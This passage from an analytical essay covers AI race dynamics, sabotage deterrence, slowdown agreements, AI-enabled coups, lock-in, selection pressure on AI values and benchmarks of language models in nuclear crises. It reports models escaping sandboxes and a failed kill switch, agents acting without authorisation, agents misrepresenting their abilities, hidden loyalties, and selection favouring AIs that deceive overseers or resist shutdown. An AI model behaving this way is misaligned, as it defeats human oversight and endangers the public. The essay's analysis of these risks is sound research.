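| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut safety if the runner-up is close behind. In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's other parameters. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's.

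Extra teams usually add danger, except that they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capabilities. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If µ is 4 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

The teams could do much better without caring any more about one another. If five teams have maximum enmity and none knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 40% and has an 8% chance of building a successful AI. If all five took every precaution, each would have a 20% chance. As in the collective-risk dilemma, though, an agreement that benefits everyone can still fail, so someone needs to check that the teams comply. A team that secretly cut its safety to 70% while the others kept their word would win 35% of the time and raise its own chance of success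 to 24.5%.

A civilization's chances depend on the number of teams, what they know, how much corner-cutting helps, and their enmity, meaning how much they dislike losing to one another. The technology largely fixes how much corner-cutting helps. Enmity is the closest of these to a value, and civilizations with less of it would be more likely to survive. If half of all civilizations had an enmity of 1 and half had 0.5, and each held one race among five teams with public capabilities, the less hostile half would make up 63% of those that avoided disaster, a modest shift for such a deadly race. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared technology. These can work without making anyone kinder.

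The model assumes that one winner takes the whole prize, but real developers sell a series of products and can learn from small failures. It also leaves out what governments would do if they saw a rival about to win.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose that states restrain one another by threatening sabotage. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear that the rival would either use it to dominate the world or lose control of it. The state could respond with cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and, if those failed, by bombing the data centres. If every state expected such sabotage, none would gain from rushing ahead.

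Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers. They recommend making it more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how a conflict would escalate.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas here a state would have to strike first, based on a guess about a rival's research. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough, or that sabotage would reliably stop it. Analysts at RAND have also questioned the analogy and warned of escalation.

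False alarms would be a serious problem. If there were a 2% chance each year that one state wrongly concluded that a rival was about to succeed, the chance of at least one such mistake in 50 years would be 64%. The nuclear powers have had false alarms about missiles, but that kind of mistake becomes clear within an hour, when no missiles arrive, whereas a mistaken belief about a secret research project could last for years.

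Deterrence of this kind might still gain time, because states have little reason to cut corners to build an AI that rivals will destroy. But it would restrain them only until training became cheap enough to hide. The threat also offers no protection if a developer loses control of its AI before anyone outside notices.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

Developers have had their first real tests of restraint in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused some of its most advanced training on 18 August and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, in an incident that affected the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident and early signs that a coming model,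 Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

A broader pause followed within five weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the internet address filter, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, a period covered in its *Managing frontier AI risk*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had cut off those models' internet access by the time training resumed.

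During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

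Ordinary business reasons could account for most of this. Few customers want an agent that breaks into other people's systems, and a company that can't contain a model can't protect its own secrets from it either. Companies also face legal risk. KSL reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of them might sue. State fines are probably a smaller worry, since the fine for a first violation of New York's new law is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and limits that fine to $1 million.

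Values may explain some of the rest. No law required OpenAI to stop, and it later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Acting alone is hard in the race model too. If one of the five ignorant teams raised its safety level from 40% to 50%, its chance of winning would fall from 20% to about 15%. Still, the pause lasted only 11 days, or 3% of a year. That is compatible with both sincere concern and a wish to fix a security fault quickly and get back to work.

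Researchers may be more worried than the people in charge. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, where many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models. Researchers also said they feared executives would choose profit over safety. This is better evidence of conscience than the pauses are, since these employees criticized the companies that pay them. But staff opinion protects a civilization only if it affects decisions, and the two companies could still race each other even if many of their researchers are worried.

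One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Deciding not to use a bomb removes much of the danger, but an AI can cause harm before anyone decides to use it. OpenAI's models, for example, escaped during training or testing. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that it might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly. Keeping models internal would also mean that only the staff of a few companies could use the most capable ones.

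### When a safety pact looks like a cartel

Many people in the industry want everyone to slow down together. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

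Within a week, paying subscribers sued all four companies. The subscribers argue that competition law forbids rivals to agree on slower progress, because customers get less for their money (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

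If the plaintiffs are right, the law allows a developer to hold back alone and lose ground to its competitors, but restricts agreements to hold back together, under which none would fall behind. Amodei had foreseen this problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between the companies.

The suit also raises a question about the companies' motives, because in a safety pact, as in a cartel, rivals agree to produce less than they could. The four companies are already among the leaders, so a general slowdown might protect their position. If they were willing to accept outside inspectors, and limits that bind even when they would rather go ahead, that would be better evidence of concern for safety than their agreement with Amodei's essay.

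OpenAI has moved some way towards such limits. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI proposes to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own scores.

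The proposal doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check that developers obeyed it or what would happen to those that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh for a first proposal, but a pact without checks or penalties leaves each team with the same reason to cheat as in the race model. Published scores could make things worse by showing each developer how close its rivals are, though they would help if an inspector could use them to enforce a limit.

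On 12 November other plaintiffs, a group of nonprofits that includes Public Citizen, sued the leading developers to block further work on the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the suit cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Developers therefore face lawsuits both for agreeing to slow down and for carrying on. Fear of liability might make them more careful, but it also gives executives a reason to say less in public about the dangers they see.

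### Bans and state control

The American government has so far mostly influenced the release of AI models. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The government's stated reason was security. A government could want control over access to protect the public, to protect itself or to deny a powerful tool to its opponents.

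The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September and which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its sponsors have little to gain commercially from a ban, so the bill is some evidence that they are concerned about the danger, though they may also be responding to worried voters.

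OpenAI itself has asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), calls for mandatory national safety requirements for the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier, and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane argues that the requirements would reduce the concentration of power, because those laboratories now largely set their own rules. The requirements would move some of that power to the state. A company that expects to be careful anyway also has a commercial reason to want its rivals under the same obligations.

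China is also moving towards national control. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (ifeng, 2026, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*). That month an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Officials in both countries have now heard the same warning, but even a government that cares little about anyone else has reason to fear an uncontrollable machine if it wants to stay in power.

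National rules would make the race safer if they reduced the number of teams without making the remaining ones more hostile. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.5 know one another's capabilities, as in the last row of the table. The chance of disaster is then 45%. If two governments took over the work and each regarded the other's success as no better than a disaster, the chance would be 42%, because the hostility between them would cancel almost all the benefit of having three fewer teams.

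## Civilizations run by AIs

AIs might come to run a civilization because its people lost control of them or gradually handed decisions over to them. Such a civilization could copy its decision-makers' values exactly, let its decision-makers prove to one another what they would do, and enforce its rules with very little human help. These abilities affect cooperation, restraint and centralization differently.

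### Values that copy exactly

Human values change a little at every handover, because children disagree with their parents and new officials reinterpret old laws. A digital mind can have a thousand copies that all start with the same aims. Exact copying would therefore remove one limit on how far survival can select for particular values. In the earlier example, the share of cautious civilizations levelled off at about 61% when civilizations switched between caution and recklessness about once a century. If they never switched, the share could keep rising.

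Copying also changes the danger of having many actors. In the earlier example, with a million people who could each devastate civilization, it had only a 37% chance of surviving the year. A million identical AIs in identical situations would either all use the dangerous technology or all leave it alone. If the chance that they use it is one in a million, the same as each person's chance in that example, civilization will almost certainly survive the year. But a flaw in their design would affect every copy, so civilization could not rely on some copies to stop the others.

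The same effect makes shared decisions less safe. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, requiring all five actors to agree, rather than letting any one go ahead alone, cut the chance of a harmful project from 58% to 0.01%. Five copies that weigh the same evidence in the same way will always agree, so under either rule the chance is 16%, the same as for a single actor. Copying therefore reduces the risk where anyone can act alone, but increases it where a civilization relies on several independent judgements.

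Copying AIs helps centralization more consistently than it helps cooperation. A ruler could fill every office with copies of one trusted mind, but copies that each want something for themselves can be rivals, as in Bostrom's example of reward-seeking machines.

### Promises that others can check

Cooperation benefits more from the ability to inspect code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it chooses. A program can be written to cooperate if the other program is identical to itself and betray it otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither could do better by submitting a different one, because the other program would then betray them. This works even if both players are completely selfish. Later researchers designed programs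 that can cooperate without being identical, because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate.

Better checks also help cooperation get started. In the earlier model of partnerships, a test that caught 95% of pretenders helped sincere cooperators only if they already made up more than 14% of the population. If inspecting code caught 99.9% of pretenders, that threshold would fall to 0.3%. AIs that could rewrite their own goals and show others the result could also make promise-keeping a final value, which is the exception Bostrom described.

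Today's AI models don't suit this scheme well, because they consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of intentions. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided the problem by having language models write their strategies as short programs, which developers can read, test and reject before use. But a program binds an AI only if the AI can't replace it later. Inspectors would also have to know that the AI was running the code they had read, and that no other AI was running in a hidden data centre.

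If code inspection lets states check each other's promises, it also makes their threats more credible. A state could show its rivals that its AIs would attack automatically unless the rivals surrendered, with no general who might back down. Code inspection might mainly produce cooperation or domination, depending partly on whether both sides could make such commitments and on who made them first.

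### Seizing power with few helpers

Human rulers need soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. Suppose a coup needs the help of 100 officers, each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The plotters then have a 0.6% chance of getting everyone's help. If AIs that always obey replace 90 of the officers, the chance rises to 60%.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a state or company could openly deploy AIs loyal to one person instead of to the law. Somebody could build secret loyalties into AIs that then spread through the government and army, and those AIs might pass the loyalties on to the systems they help design. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AIs that are far better than anyone else's at strategy,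 persuasion or cyberattacks.

Their proposed safeguards include forbidding AIs from helping with coups, auditing for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the best systems so that they can check one another. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview of routes to AI catastrophe, also lists enhanced surveillance and AIs successfully aligned with bad values. It describes the threat as convincing but notes that there has been little empirical work on it.

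AI enforcement thus strengthens centralization most directly. It could also strengthen restraint, since the same obedient AIs could close every dangerous laboratory. But the people who carried out the coup would decide what to restrain, and they would have shown that they were willing to take large risks for power.

People could lose power to AIs without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AIs take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people may not be able to make up for that by voting or by choosing what to buy. The losses reinforce one another, because companies that depend less on people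 can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that no longer depends on people's taxes has less reason to resist.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose any say in how their civilization is run, even if no AI is hostile and no group plans it. Their argument is weaker if people keep legal ownership of the machines and the machines faithfully carry out their owners' wishes. But an owner whose AIs were less profitable because they respected other people might lose business to a more ruthless owner. This process need not raise the hazard rate, and a planet could become safer from war and plague while it happened, so selection by survival would do nothing to prevent it.

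### Institutions that last for millions of years

Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI would make lock-in possible for extremely long periods. Past institutions decayed because their members died, changed their minds or misread their founders' intentions. An institution run by AIs could store complete minds that understood its values, consult them about new situations, and restore them from backups if they drifted.

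Storage errors are easy to control. Suppose an institution keeps seven copies of its values, each with an independent 0.1% chance of corruption every year, and replaces any that differ from the majority. Corrupted copies could form a majority only if at least four were corrupted in the same year. The chance of this is about 3.5 in 100 billion a year, or less than 4% over a billion years.

Copies in many places would protect the institution from natural disasters, so the remaining threats would be rebellion and attack. Finnveden and his co-authors think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They don't argue that anyone will do this. Their claim also depends on people being able to give AIs the intended values. If people fail at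 that, the institution might preserve the wrong values just as well.

Lock-in would answer Caplan's doubt about whether a tyranny could manage its succession, because an AI ruler would never need a successor. Lock-in would also provide the lasting traits that the argument about survivors requires. But a civilization might lock in its values before it faces the danger that tests them.

Suppose one civilization's hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, while another's starts at 1% but halves every century. For about the first 1,400 years, the first civilization is more likely to have survived. After that, the second is, because the first's risk never falls, whereas the second has about a 24% chance of lasting indefinitely.

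Fixed values needn't mean a fixed hazard rate. An institution run by AIs that wanted only to preserve its founder's religion would still have reason to study pathogens, build defences and change its policies. But it couldn't decide that the religion itself had become dangerous. If the founder had commanded believers never to restrict research, the AIs might correctly predict that an experiment would be fatal and still allow it.

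Selection can eliminate civilizations whose values are frozen, but it can't improve their values. The survivors would hold whatever values their founders happened to have when those values were frozen, apart from any that proved fatal.

### Whether competition makes AIs selfish

Selection among the AIs within a civilization could shape values much more strongly than selection among civilizations, since AIs can multiply quickly and successful ones can replace the rest. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that this selection will tend to produce selfish systems. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system has any feelings about itself. AIs vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and companies and armies drop those that perform badly. A system that deceives its overseers, gathers resources or makes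 itself hard to switch off may therefore spread further than one that doesn't.

Vallstrom expects the opposite. He argues that any AIs that evolve will face the same cooperation problems as living things, and that neural networks can use the solutions evolution has already found. He adds that long lives might make superintelligent machines more cooperative, since patience tends to go with cooperation.

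Vallstrom and Hendrycks could both be right, but about different relationships. Two AIs of similar strength could help each other as Vallstrom's food-sharing hunters do. But people might eventually have little to offer a superintelligent machine, and Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind altruism in nature would protect people then. AIs could cooperate well with one another and still treat people as an obstacle, much as Choi and Bowles's parochial altruists treated outsiders.

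The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that developing AI is more like breeding domestic animals than like evolution in the wild. Developers and buyers choose which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient and harmless ones, as breeders chose tame dogs. Even fierce competition between companies needn't favour selfish AIs if customers want helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

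The comparison works only if buyers select for what they want. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how that can fail. In its simulation, 20 agents received the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Every answer earned an agent 100 units. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions.

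One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other charged one unit for each token, a piece of text roughly the size of a short word, and didn't penalize errors. Text use fell by about half, but accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the model needs to write out its working to get the sums right. The surviving instructions told agents to be silent and show no reasoning. The agents received no feedback and didn't know the markets existed, so they couldn't have planned these changes. When agents were removed at random instead, accuracy drifted up to 67%, so the rewording alone is very unlikely to have caused the fall to 10%.

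A real buyer would soon notice that a calculator gave wrong answers, so the result matters more for qualities that buyers can't easily check, such as honesty or caution about rare disasters. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents competed for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

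Buyers can also get exactly what they want while leaving everyone else worse off. Willis and colleagues asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three cooperation games, including a collective-risk game. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies when told to favour the group and 512 when told to favour itself. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of higher earners.

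| Game | Users with group-minded AIs, groups of 4 | Users with group-minded AIs, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a shared benefit | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. The users chose their AIs freely, and in large groups their choices left nearly everyone worse off. The disaster game was especially hard because contributing took one unit from a player and success was worth two. In a single round, contributing is worthwhile only if the chance that it decides the outcome is above 50%. If players contribute independently at the same rate, that chance never exceeds 44% in groups of four or about 10% in groups of 64.

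The simulation leaves out reputation, negotiation and punishment, and its users can't inspect one another's strategies, so promises they could check might change the result. But domestication by itself protects an AI's owner, and a civilization facing a shared danger needs AIs to also protect people who don't own them.

Selection can also affect different models differently. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a donation game over ten generations, and the more successful half survived each generation. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. If the outcome depends this much on the underlying model, neither Hendrycks's prediction nor Vallstrom's holds for AIs in general.

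### What current models do in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also tested how existing models make dangerous decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one.

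At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war. Shared values didn't prevent nuclear use either. When Claude played against a copy of itself, at least one side had used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended in the seventh.

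Payne's scenarios pushed the models towards conflict. Some included a warning to the leader that the opportunity might not come again, and the briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable. A model that acts aggressively in that role may be playing it as written.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, in many variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, though models threatened nuclear force in 8% to 22%. The researchers asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation questions. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea,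 compared with 10% when advising the United States.

Whether an AI recommends a nuclear strike can even depend on the language it is using. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a strategy game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In another test, the country was already winning and the prompt was in English. The model recommended a strike in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended a strike in most runs whatever the language.

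GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its record shows how little a single test reveals.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choosing one of five responses to a written crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Leading a country with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Leading a country with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | Advising on a final move with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs, depending on the version |

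The percentages measure different things, because a game contains many decisions and an answer contains only one. But a model that almost never uses nuclear weapons in one test and nearly always does in another doesn't have a simple disposition for or against them.

Models from different companies also seem to have different moral leanings. In an early test with 30 invented dilemmas, GPT-5.1 generally favoured reducing suffering and Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer with a written constitution that treated it as very likely that advanced civilizations share norms. These differences are some evidence against the idea that AIs naturally arrive at the same values, though all three models learned largely from human writing.

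### From trained behaviour to selected behaviour

Companies trained these models on human texts and then rewarded the answers they wanted. The models' behavior comes from this training, not from the destruction of civilizations run by more reckless models. Testing them can therefore show at most which values a civilization might start with, before dangerous technologies have destroyed any civilizations. The models are also few and closely related, and a nuclear strike in a game has no consequences for them.

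Selection can quickly change how a trained model behaves. Pilgrim and colleagues applied selection only to Claude Sonnet 4.6's instructions, not to the model itself, and 25 rounds produced either a careful calculator or a nearly useless one. Willis and colleagues studied GPT-5.4 Mini in the collective-risk game, where its group-minded strategies cooperated in 91% of the situations tested. But after users in groups of 64 had copied one another for many generations, 80% of them were using the same model with selfish instructions.
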